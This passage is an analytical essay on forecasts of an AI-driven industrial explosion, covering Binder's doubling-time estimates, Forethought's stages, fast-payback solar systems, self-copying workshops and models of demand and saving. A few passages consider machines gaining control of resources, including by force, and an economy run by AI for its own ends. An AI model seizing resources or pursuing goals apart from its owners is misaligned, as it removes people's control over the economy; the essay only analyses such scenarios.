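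An automated economy could not rely on 1947 production methods alone, because nobody made robots or computer chips then. Binder therefore treated each year's economy as an island with its own production methods. The 2017 island supplies robots and computing to the others, and the islands trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity. For every good they can trade, a computer program picks the year with the cheapest method. Only 97 of the 398 sectors are similar enough across the years to compare. Heavy industrial materials mostly come from the oldest islands, and most machinery comes from the 1987 island.

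| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, with offices and staff services | 0.68 | 12.2 months |
| 2017, without them | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| 2017, with all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 months |
| Best of several years, most comparable goods only, without offices and staff services | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Best of several years, all comparable goods, with better management and cheaper equipment as well | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

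The figure of 1.12 is the more reliable of the two that use old methods, because it is based on goods that can be compared in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. For many of the other goods, Binder had to compare inflation-adjusted dollar values, which is risky when a machine tool from 1987 and one from 2017 do different things. His own central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

Forecasters usually picture an automated factory as a vast plant with hardly anyone in it, which is what high human wages have been pushing manufacturers to build. An economy that had to grow quickly might instead use simple machines with many robots around them. Those robots would do the lifting, loading and adjusting that people did in 1947, which may require more dexterous bodies than a modern plant does. Dropping the assumption that labour is expensive, which comes from human workers, can therefore make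 another assumption drawn from them more reasonable, that robots will have capable hands.

### Forethought's three stages

In some forecasts, human labour doesn't disappear all at once. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides the process into stages and keeps people at work for part of it.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed |
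|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, on instructions from AI | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Autonomous robot factories | A mix at first, then only robots and other machines | Doubles about every year to begin with |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Could eventually double in days or weeks |

While AI directs human labour, workers might wear cameras and microphones and get advice on each task as they do it. Forethought gets its tenfold increase in output by multiplying three rough gains and rounding down: a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms, and a doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. The tripling looks generous, since good plants are only about 50% above average in the available data.

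Offices would already be losing their purpose at this stage, because AI would do the thinking, but factories would need more lockers, canteens and parking than they have now. A forecast of workplaces built for people is therefore right for this stage, even if it is wrong for the next. People would also keep some jobs into the period of robot factories, wherever they still had a strong advantage over machines.

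Forethought estimates the doubling time of robot factories in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital. This suggests that the capital could copy itself in about two years, and running day and night under better management might shorten that to one year or less. The second assumes a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories for the robots, and of building them in a rush, would lengthen this to between one and two years, but savings on human cognitive labour would shorten it to about one.

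These estimates agree with Binder's but don't independently confirm them. Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of manufacturing output with capital, and manufacturers' capital presumably includes their offices too. The robots would also get easier to make. Based on learning curves in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

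The figure of days or weeks for nanotechnology comes from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but they don't have to build chip factories to do it. Forethought therefore treats the biological figure as an upper limit on speed.

### Objections to rapid growth

Some tasks may resist automation, and a production line can move only as fast as its slowest step, which economists call a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links would limit explosive growth. They find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Automation has helped mainly by moving work from people to these faster-improving machines, so the tasks that stay with people hold back the rest.

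Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to handle one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have worked out how to do the rest. At one doubling a year, twentyfold growth takes a little over four years. This reply is more convincing for jobs people can learn quickly, such as feeding cables through a panel, than for those that take ten years of training. If the remaining tasks are spread through every plant, the plants also have to stay fit for people. The offices could close, but many of the smaller savings would have to wait, which Binder's figure for the human-presence cut doesn't account for.

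A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that making advanced chips could become the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that building more capacity in advance can make up for long lead times. He conceded that he had not studied the question in detail, and that chips could slow growth substantially if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumed. His argument is convincing for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but less so for the first few years, when everyone would be bidding for the same chip factories.

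The objection that adoption would be slow is easier to answer. New technologies often take decades to spread, but Binder argues that this would only delay the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like an influx of skilled labourers than like the car or the railway, since firms already know how to use labour. That seems right for software, but robots still have to be built and delivered. The estimate of four years before energy output doubles leaves out that time, because it assumes full automation from the start.

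Governments could also forbid or restrict automated industry. Binder thinks a complete stop is unlikely because the profits would be enormous and the factories could go almost anywhere. If one US state banned the robots, another would welcome them, and countries would face the same temptation. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces a podcast interview with him, lists annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation" among its topics. The figures of 0.68 and 0.88, however, allow no time for permits. If regulation left new buildings unproductive for an effective two years, growth without the human-presence cut would be about 0.48, and doubling would take about 17 months. Growth could therefore stay rapid under rules that slow construction, and only rules that prohibit construction nearly everywhere would stop it. Governments have occasionally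 achieved such widespread bans on weapons, but seldom on anything that would make them so rich.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than the explosive forecasts. It partly argues against endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from new ideas produced within the economy. That criticism may weaken other forecasts, but it hardly affects Binder's calculation, which assumes no new ideas after AGI.

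Grilo (2026) makes the more damaging complaint, in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post sharing the same interview, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is correct about the arithmetic. An input-output table contains no information about whether machines will be able to do all the jobs in it, or whether the owners will want to reinvest. Binder's arguments about competition and profit do address likelihood, but they are ordinary political judgements, and the data on 398 sectors adds no support to them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows that economists who predict slow growth may be right if they are really predicting that full automation will not happen. The calculation does rule out accepting full automation and still expecting growth of a few per cent a year because factories cannot be built any faster.

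### Offices compared with workers

The supply of workers limits growth much more than human-serving capital does. Physical output now doubles every few decades, according to Binder. If it doubles every 25 years, it takes about 83 years to grow tenfold. A fully automated economy that kept all its offices and staff services would grow tenfold in 3.4 years once it had the right mix of industries. Without those offices and services, it would take 2.6 years.

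A forecast that mistakenly includes offices will therefore give a date that is wrong by months. The error grows to most of a century if the forecast assumes that the number of workers will keep limiting production, even though machines can do all the work and build more machines. The smaller error could still matter between rivals. If two automated economies started out equal and only one dropped its human-serving capital and services, it would be producing about 2.7 times as much as the other after five years.

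## Equipment lifetimes, sizes and power systems designed for machines

An automated economy without offices could still be full of machines built to last for decades. Buyers choose such machines today because capital grows slowly. At a real interest rate of 5%, output in ten years is worth about 60% as much as the same output now. In an economy that doubled every year, it would be worth about a thousandth as much, because output available now could be invested in new capacity and double ten times by then.

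If a machine produces the same amount every year, shortening its life from thirty years to five cuts its value by 72% at 5% interest, but by only 3% in an economy that doubles every year. A builder in the fast economy would therefore accept the shorter life in exchange for almost any saving on the purchase price. Over thirty years that economy would grow about a billionfold, so a machine that lasted that long would be a negligible share of the capital stock for nearly all its life.

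Cheaper equipment wears out faster, and some equipment cannot be made much cheaper. A foundation has to carry its load and a cable its current, however soon the owner plans to scrap them. In the third part of his series, Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment. With those cuts, growth rises from 0.68 to just under 0.85 a year, and about half the gain comes from lighter industrial and commercial buildings. No tests support the individual estimates, and Binder is unsure that builders could achieve them all. The case for flimsy equipment also depends on continued growth, since an owner who expected growth to stop in two years would want machines that last longer than that.

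### Energy payback time

Short lifetimes matter most for power systems. Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

Energy payback time limits how fast solar power can grow, because existing panels have to supply the energy to build new ones. With a payback time of T days, a set of panels produces enough energy each day to build 1/T of another set, so the number of panels can grow at a rate of at most 1/T a day, which gives a minimum doubling time of 0.69T days. A ten-day payback time allows a doubling about every seven days at best, even if labour, land and machines are free.

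Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Binder calculated how long each industry would take to reproduce its own capital, including everything its suppliers use, in an economy without human-serving capital. Solar power generation takes 1.6 years, compared with 29 days for machine tools and 19 for steel. Switching from fossil fuels to solar power lowers the economy's maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, before any construction delays. According to Binder, an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would double in closer to two years than one.

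Energy is the tightest limit on this economy's growth. If energy were unlimited, the fossil-fuelled version would grow at about 1.5 a year instead of 1.15, and the time needed to make machine tools and steel would then limit its growth.

### A solar panel that lasts one year

In the fourth part of the series, Binder drops the restriction to production methods that industry has already used and asks how little energy could build a complete solar power system, given decades of engineering progress but no exotic physics. Fossil fuels and nuclear power could also, in principle, have energy payback times of days to weeks. Binder chose solar over them because fossil fuels are finite and warm the climate, and nuclear stations take a long time to build.

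Most of the mass in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel, which has to last only one year, is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Machines would unroll it over the ground, like the sheeting farmers use to cover soil, and pin it down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared, an arrangement called a tandem cell.

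Averaged over day and night, a square metre of a sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight, and the film would turn 40 of them into electricity. Making a square metre of film takes about 4.1 MJ, roughly half of it for the plastic, so the film would take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it. Moving and storing the power takes far more energy than collecting it. The next table covers a system with batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line.

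| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Time to pay it back |
|---|---|---|
| Film panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Whole system | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The panels take longer than 28 hours here because the field must be larger to make up for losses in the batteries and the line. Batteries still save energy overall at this distance. Without them, the line would have to carry the midday peak and would need about 2.5 times as much conductor, which would raise the payback time to 12.3 days.

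The power line is long partly because people have often built cities and industries far from the sunniest land. An automated economy could put many of its factories beside the panels. With no long-distance line, the payback time falls to 4.3 days. Some power or material would still have to be transported, because ore deposits can't be relocated.

Speed also changes which components are worth using. Binder chose iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material. His power converters use silicon switches because crystals of the better material, silicon carbide, grow too slowly, even though silicon makes the converter's iron core 2.7 times heavier.

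Even with a one-year life, the system would return about 35 times the energy used to build it. A silicon panel that takes one year to generate the energy used to make it and lasts 25 years returns about 25 times that energy, before counting any batteries or long power lines.

### From a ten-day payback to a sixteen-day doubling

The 10.4 days cover the energy used to make the panels, wires and batteries, but not the energy used to build the factories that make them. In a slow-growing economy, building the factories adds little, because each one spreads its construction energy over decades of output. In a fast-growing economy, most factories are new. If the economy grows at rate g, the average age of its equipment is 1/g, which leaves little time to spread the construction energy.

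Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before the energy that has gone into its products equals the energy that built it. His aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build. The aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules, so the cell breaks even after about 16 days. If making a material adds t days to the payback time and its plant has a breakeven time of b days, the plant itself adds another g × t × b days. Adding up all 36 processes gives a total payback time of 10.4 + 154g days. Since growth cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, the limit satisfies

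g(10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is about 0.054 a day. At that growth rate the payback time is 18.6 days, and the system doubles in 13.

Delays lengthen this further. Refining copper takes about a week, a smelter has to warm up slowly so its lining does not crack, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
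| Energy to build the power system | 7 days |
| The same, with supply delays | 9 days |
| Power system and factories, no delays | 13 days |
| Power system and factories, with supply and construction delays | 16 days |

The least familiar assumption is that robots could build most of the factories in two to three weeks, and the slowest in five. Claude supplied these estimates. Ordinary factories take one to two years to build. If every plant took a full year, with the energy spent evenly over that year, the same formula would give a doubling time of about seven weeks. Other changes have less effect on the doubling time. With factories as heavily equipped as today's, it would be 32 days, not counting delays. If every step in the supply chain added twelve days of transport and waiting, it would still be no more than about a month.

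### Materials, untested parts and the rest of the economy

The world uses about 18 terawatts (TW) of power. At full speed, Binder's system would grow from that level to 100 TW, about two and a half doublings, in under six weeks. By then it would have needed more caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite layers, than current known reserves contain.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Known reserves |
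|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 million tonnes | 3.1 million | At most 0.19 million |
| Iodine | 9.1 million | 91 million | 6.3 million |
| Tin | 1.2 million | 12 million | 6.0 million |
| Nickel | 26 million | 259 million | 140 million |
| Copper | 88 million | 884 million | 980 million |

Reserves are only what miners can extract profitably now, and known nickel deposits hold at least 350 million tonnes. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would be more expensive. Mining enough caesium would be harder, but Binder thinks engineers could design perovskite layers without it. The amounts in the table are enough to build the system once. The film lasts a year, so its owners would have to recycle these elements or mine more, although worn-out panels would be a tiny fraction of the total while growth was fast.

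Nobody has deployed perovskite tandem cells at scale. The best all-perovskite tandem in a laboratory is 28% efficient, slightly above the 25% Binder assumes for his panel, and the film would have to survive outdoors for one year instead of 25 years. His preferred battery catalyst has run for only hundreds of hours, and a year is 8,760 hours. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only to about 50%. Binder, who developed the design with Claude's help, warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. A payback time of around ten days is more believable than any single line of the calculation, because the energy is spread over many materials and no single mistake would change the total much.

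Concluding that the whole economy could double in sixteen days is a bigger step, because robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in production, and Binder assumes that AGI could cut such times by two thirds. An economy doubling every sixteen days would grow nearly fourfold in the remaining 30 days, so it would always be much larger when chips were finished than when their production began. Builders could compensate by starting more chips in advance, at a cost. The solar calculation therefore shows that energy need not prevent doubling in weeks, but not that the other industries could keep up.

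### Smaller machines

Machines are also sized around people. A standard lathe suits a standing machinist, and many of the parts it makes go into things that people sit in, carry or live in. Machines that mainly built other machines could be smaller, and they would probably be faster, because a cutting tool that moves at the same speed over a fifth of the distance finishes in a fifth of the time.

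In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman (2024) used this argument to design a workshop he calls an Autofac, a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms. Inside, a robot 30 centimetres tall uses a lathe, a mill and other tools, all a fifth of normal size. People supply steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the robot builds a second shed with the same contents.

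Feynman estimates that a human machinist would take about a year to build a copy of a full-size machine shop. Working at one-fifth scale divides that time by five, and working nonstop divides it by four. He then doubles the result because the robot would be clumsier than a person, which gives a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. A full-size robotic shop would take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years, one full-size shop weighing 6,250 kilograms would become about 100 tonnes of machinery, while a single Autofac would become about 50,000 tonnes.

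Starting with small machines could be faster even if the final product had to be large. Feynman would let the Autofacs copy themselves at the smallest practical size for as long as possible and build larger versions only near the end. This is the turnpike argument applied to machine size instead of the mix of industries.

The five-week estimate is optimistic compared with what living things and other designs achieve. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed machines. The trend is

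t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^¼

with time in seconds and mass in kilograms. It predicts about seven months for something that weighs one kilogram and a year and a half for something that weighs 50, so an Autofac would be about fifteen times faster than the trend. Shrinking a workshop to a fifth of its length reduces its mass by a factor of 125. On this trend that makes it only 3.3 times faster, not five. Freitas and Merkle note, however, that rigid machinery may follow a steeper rule than organisms do, and the steeper rule would give the full factor of five.

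Replication time also depends on how finished the parts are when they arrive. A small LEGO robot copied itself unusually quickly because it assembled ready-made pieces. Similarly, the five-week estimate for the Autofac, a steel workshop, assumes that a large economy supplies the parts it cannot make. Even after Autofacs had built their own windmills and steel mill, each new one would need a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, containing electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and other such parts. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years, which would require a million tonnes of starter packs from the rest of the world. Readers of the post objected that most of the industrial effort goes into these packs, because making them requires producing chips, circuit boards, plastics and lubricants.

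Some equipment would have to stay large for reasons unrelated to human size. A small furnace loses heat too quickly, and Feynman guesses that a steel mill needs to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about 100 Autofacs. Small electric motors are bulky for the power they provide. Forecasters who imagine enormous steelworks are therefore probably right, but they would need a separate argument for enormous lathes.

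The idea of a machine that contains everything it needs to reproduce may come from biology. One reader of *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* argued that a superintelligence could manage a complicated supply chain, so the smallest system able to copy itself might be nearly the whole planetary economy. Only the cost of transport would favour a compact seed, for example on Mars. A large supply chain seems more likely on Earth, where ships can bring chips from one specialised factory to thousands of workshops.

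### Flies, rats and algae

Organisms copy themselves much faster than any factory. Forethought bases its limit of days or weeks for robot doubling times partly on fruit flies. At 29 °C, a fly develops from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day.

These flies show that matter can organise itself into a moving, sensing body very quickly. But they start with food that other organisms have made, whereas an industrial system starts with rock, air and sunlight. They also cannot run new instructions the way a computer can, as Forethought acknowledges, so nobody could direct a swarm of them to build a power station. Rats are stronger and have more capable brains, but they also depend on food made by other organisms.

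Algae are the closer comparison for a power system, since they live on light, water and simple chemicals. The fastest kinds double every couple of hours in good conditions, so no general law requires anything powered by sunlight to take months to reproduce. Algae could not power an industrial economy, though, because they don't generate electricity, form stable large structures or send energy over long distances. They don't have to make the wires, towers and batteries that account for most of the payback time in Binder's design.

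Forethought's limit could be too high or too low. Animals did not evolve to be the fastest possible self-copying factories, so engineers might do better, but they would also have to make parts that no animal grows.

### Molecular manufacturing

Nanotechnology is the last stage of the industrial explosion Forethought describes. It takes miniaturisation to its limit, and its machines could build a wide range of structures. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast page from January 2026, calls it "atomically precise manufacturing". The argument is again that small things are faster to build, partly because they have more surface area for their mass and can take in material more quickly.

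*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 suggestion that an operator use a remote-controlled machine shop to build a quarter-size copy of it, as the first step toward machines small enough to handle atoms. Freitas and Merkle estimate that replicators built with mature nanotechnology could copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. Early versions would be much slower. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the first simple molecular assembler would probably be a large device with tiny tool tips, and it might have to move heavy parts to place each component.

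Forethought also calculates whether robots could reach that doubling speed before they ran out of energy on Earth. It assumes that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could run 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each, roughly the power of a human body. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when it made the estimate, so there was room for a billionfold increase. Extending the learning curves of other industries over that increase cuts the doubling time from a year to a few hours in the middle case and a few days in the cautious one. The most aggressive case gives less than a second, which is impossible for a humanoid, so the trend must break at some point. The calculation is therefore weak evidence for a doubling time of hours. It also assumes that each robot uses about as much power as a human body, although machines at this stage would have little reason to match that.

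Some of Binder's limits would remain even with perfect control of atoms. Batteries could store only as much energy as chemical bonds allow, and conductors would still lose power over distance. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would still take weeks to double. It could double faster if its machines worked right beside the solar panels that powered them. The thickness of the panels would then set the limit, and Binder cannot rule out that energy production could double in several days.

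## Consumer demand and the measurement of growth

However quickly machines could copy themselves, a firm has little reason to build a factory unless it expects someone to buy the factory's output. Today the buyer is usually a household, directly or indirectly. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. This makes it natural to assume that all production is ultimately for human consumers, and that there would be no reason for the economy to grow without them.

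### Who will buy the output?

This argument usually starts with wages. A company replaces its staff with AI, and its costs fall. Its former workers then spend less, so the businesses they bought from lose sales. Some of those businesses automate too, and their former workers also spend less. Each firm saves on wages, but its customers are mostly other firms' workers. Once enough firms have automated, nobody can afford what the machines make, and growth stops.

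A maker of cheap washing machines could easily lose its customers when automation replaces their jobs. The whole economy need not lose sales, because the wages that firms stop paying turn into profits or lower prices. Suppose, as an invented example, that an economy sells $100 of output a year and pays $60 to workers and $40 to owners. The workers spend all their wages, while the owners spend $20 on themselves and invest $20. After full automation, the owners receive the whole $100. If they spend $30 on themselves and $70 on new machines, firms still sell everything they make, but they sell many more machine tools and far fewer groceries.

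Sales would fall short if the owners tried to hold on to the money instead of spending or investing it. That could cause a recession during a sudden transition, but machines that paid for themselves within months would give owners a strong reason to invest. Moving income from workers to owners might also raise investment. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less of their income than people who live mainly on capital. Investment could fall, however, if most of the capital belonged to retirees who wanted to spend it soon.

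In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson published a model in which wages collapse and growth takes off at the same time. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes that the economy can either consume its output or turn it into more capital, including machines that do human jobs. The growth rate is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology (1% a year), h is population growth (1.5%), and p is how fast computers get cheaper (about 35%, which halves their price every two years). The other letters are the weights of labour (α), other capital (β) and computers (γ) in production. With people doing the work, he sets these at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, and the economy grows at 4.3% a year. When machines can do every job, labour's weight moves to computers, so α becomes zero and γ becomes 0.27. Growth rises to 45%, and the doubling time falls from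 16 years to 18 months.

Wages in this model eventually fall as fast as computer prices, but people as a group can still get richer if they keep a constant share of the capital. Hanson also considers customers who want a real person to serve them, perhaps for status. If human-only work keeps a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months and wages rise with output. The model is simple, since new capital is ready instantly and never wears out, but it counters the argument about wages because its growth depends on owners who keep investing, regardless of how little workers have to spend.

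### Industries that sell to one another

A harder version of the objection is that owners buy machines only to make something people will eventually want. In his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander explored what would happen if that link broke. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its staff support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its final customer is a mother driving her child to football practice. Software and robots replace the inventor, the staff and the chief executive. An automated fund then buys the company, which switches to making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Alexander calls an economy made up entirely of such firms "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", though it would still dig mines, build railways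 and perhaps reach other planets.

In the smallest version of an economy without human customers, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so the pair could keep growing.

Alexander doubts that such a loop would form on purpose. The first companies sell to people and later ones sell to those companies, so every firm should serve some human want, if only indirectly. He thinks a loop could still arise by accident, or through many small departures from what people want. Two pricing programs once drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million by reacting to each other. Traders have considered building floating platforms halfway between New York and London to profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and he isn't sure whose needs that would serve.

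In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (Consulting by RPM, 2016), the economist Robert Murphy replied that robots could not multiply out of control if people owned the iron ore. Ownership would give people a veto, but mine owners sell ore to whoever pays most, and automated companies could offer a high price. People would also lose the veto if an AI owned the mine or if nobody could enforce the owners' rights.

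A growing loop would need many more than two industries. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a January 2026 LessWrong post by a former manufacturing engineer, disputes the common estimate that automating a share X of the economy can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − X). Binder's twentyfold growth when people keep one task in twenty follows from the same arithmetic. The estimate is correct if every sector has to grow in proportion, but the post points out that making ten times as many machines does not require ten times as many lawsuits, doctors' appointments or daycare places. Mining, metalworking and machine-building could therefore grow by trading mostly with each other, while buying a few things they could not make, such as semiconductors.

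A commenter objected that almost everything in an economy depends on almost everything else within a few steps, so the core would have to be about as large as a big country's economy. The engineer agreed that it would be very large, but thought it would still be much smaller than today's manufacturing, which mainly makes consumer goods. Steel, copper and concrete would all be made inside the core, so the dense connections between them would not be an obstacle. Growth would stall if the core depended on something outside it that could not expand. Chips are the obvious candidate, so a core that doubled every year would soon have to make its own.

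### Machines as economic actors

Economists usually assume a distinction between customers and equipment in their models. Korinek (2018) calls this approach "classical (anthropocentric) economics" in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| What they take from output | Consumption | Investment |
| What they supply | Labour | Capital services |
| What describes their behaviour | Preferences | Technology |

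Korinek imagines a visitor from another galaxy who sees people constantly checking little black boxes and cannot tell whether the people or the boxes are in charge. The visitor would probably conclude that two kinds of moderately intelligent entity live together. His model likewise treats humans and machines as two kinds of entity that both contribute to production and use some of the output to maintain themselves and multiply. Bread for a machinist and electricity for a robot therefore play the same role, and the model allows an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines".

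The prices of the computing and equipment that machines need fall faster than the prices of the things people buy, many of which take human labour to produce. The same economy could therefore be growing quickly when measured using the prices of what machines need, but slowly when measured using consumer prices.

Korinek's model shows that a machine-only economy is possible, but not how machines would gain control of resources. He suggests that machines could accumulate resources through higher productivity or greater patience, or take them by force. An economics professor who commented on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, another LessWrong post, reports that colleagues typically tacitly assume AI will always be a tool in people's hands. That may be right, but it is a forecast about control, and a growth model that treats machines only as capital provides no evidence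 for it.

### The household inside growth models

Human consumers also enter growth forecasts through the saving rate. Many models set it by imagining a household that weighs consumption now against consumption later, which leads to the Ramsey rule:

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the growth rate with everything reinvested, and ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which the household discounts later enjoyment. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as the household gets richer. Doubling consumption halves the value of one more unit if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

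The rule comes from comparing a unit of output consumed today with a unit invested. The invested unit grows at rate r, while the value the household puts on each later unit falls at rate ρ because the household is impatient, and at rate ηg because it will be richer. The household has no reason to change how much it saves when the gain equals the sum of the two losses, so r = ρ + ηg, and rearranging gives the rule.

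*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the rule to its growth rates after construction delays and costlier mining.

| How plants operate | Growth per year, all output reinvested | Growth per year, with household consumption |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Emergency utilisation | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| No stops | 0.95 | 0.57 |

At emergency utilisation, consumption lengthens the doubling time from 14 months to about 26. The rates in the last column fit an impatience of 10% a year and an η of 1.5. Most estimates of η for this kind of problem lie between 1 and 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. With the same impatience, the doubling time at emergency utilisation would be 17 months if η were 1 and 34 months if it were 2.

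Binder's simpler figure is that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods and services to people. Since people now consume about four-fifths of output, cutting their share to half would make them poorer at first. Output would have to grow by 60% to restore their consumption, which would take about 14 months at that pace. These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, so the wait would be longer at the start.

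Binder expects rivalry between owners, which could push saving above what the household in the model would choose. Suppose two countries start equal and each could grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. A government that feared its rival might restrict consumption, whatever its citizens preferred.

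Both ρ and η describe people, who die and who value a tenth meal less than a first. Including them is reasonable if people own the machines. An AI that wanted as many copies of some object as possible, and valued each one equally, would have an η of zero and would reinvest everything for as long as the growth rate exceeded its ρ. Applying the household's saving rate to an economy that AI controls is therefore an anthropocentric assumption, and at emergency utilisation it cuts the forecast growth rate almost in half.

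Human preferences might not slow growth for long. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines keep getting better at copying themselves, people save enough for growth to accelerate at any fixed value of η. For people to save little enough to prevent this, η would have to rise quickly enough as they got richer, meaning that they would come close to wanting nothing more.

### Tasks that only people do

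The number of machines could grow much faster than consumption. In one model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, machines build other machines without human help, but consumer goods still take some human labour. Consumption then grows at a fraction of the rate of the machine stock. If that fraction were a third, 60% annual growth in machines would raise consumption by 20% a year. If labour were harder to replace in consumer goods, consumption growth might hardly speed up even as the number of machines grew rapidly. Trammell and Korinek report little sign so far, in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, of a boom led by machine-making.

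This helps explain why forecasts from bottleneck models differ so much from Binder's. Jones and Tonetti simulate the future of an economy held back by weak links. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but so gradually that output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines had taken over in the past.

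In one version of their model, people always keep a small set of tasks, and labour's share of income eventually rises to 100%, the opposite of what the argument about lost wages predicts. If machines make everything else abundant and production still needs a few human tasks, the people who do them can charge almost anything. Workers would have plenty to spend, and growth would be slow because there were too few of them. Growth cannot be limited by too little demand for labour and too little supply of it at the same time, so a forecaster who expects growth to stall has to choose one explanation.

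Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work expands or becomes infinitely valuable, and calls all other work supplementary. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and output then grows as fast as computing power. People still earn wages because their work saves computing power that the economy can use elsewhere. On average they earn more than before AGI, but their share of total income falls to zero. World computing capacity is now about 10²¹ operations per second, and Restrepo cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ operations per second for each brain, ten billion people would add only 10²⁸.

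Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, and feeding and sheltering people. Energy and maintenance pass the removal test. Food and housing pass only if people remain, and even then a population of fixed size does not need endlessly more food. Restrepo allows that the boundary of bottleneck work depends on future preferences and the structure of production. If an AI without human dependants controlled the economy, hospitals and farms could shrink while output grew, and a model that required them to expand would be wrong about what limits growth.

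### Why GDP could miss a build-out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor guide to which of these futures is happening. It counts spending on final goods, including new machines, but not inputs that firms use up to make other products. In Alexander's loop, GDP would include a mining robot as investment, but would not count the steel in it separately. Trade between machines therefore shows up in GDP, at least while they are buying equipment.

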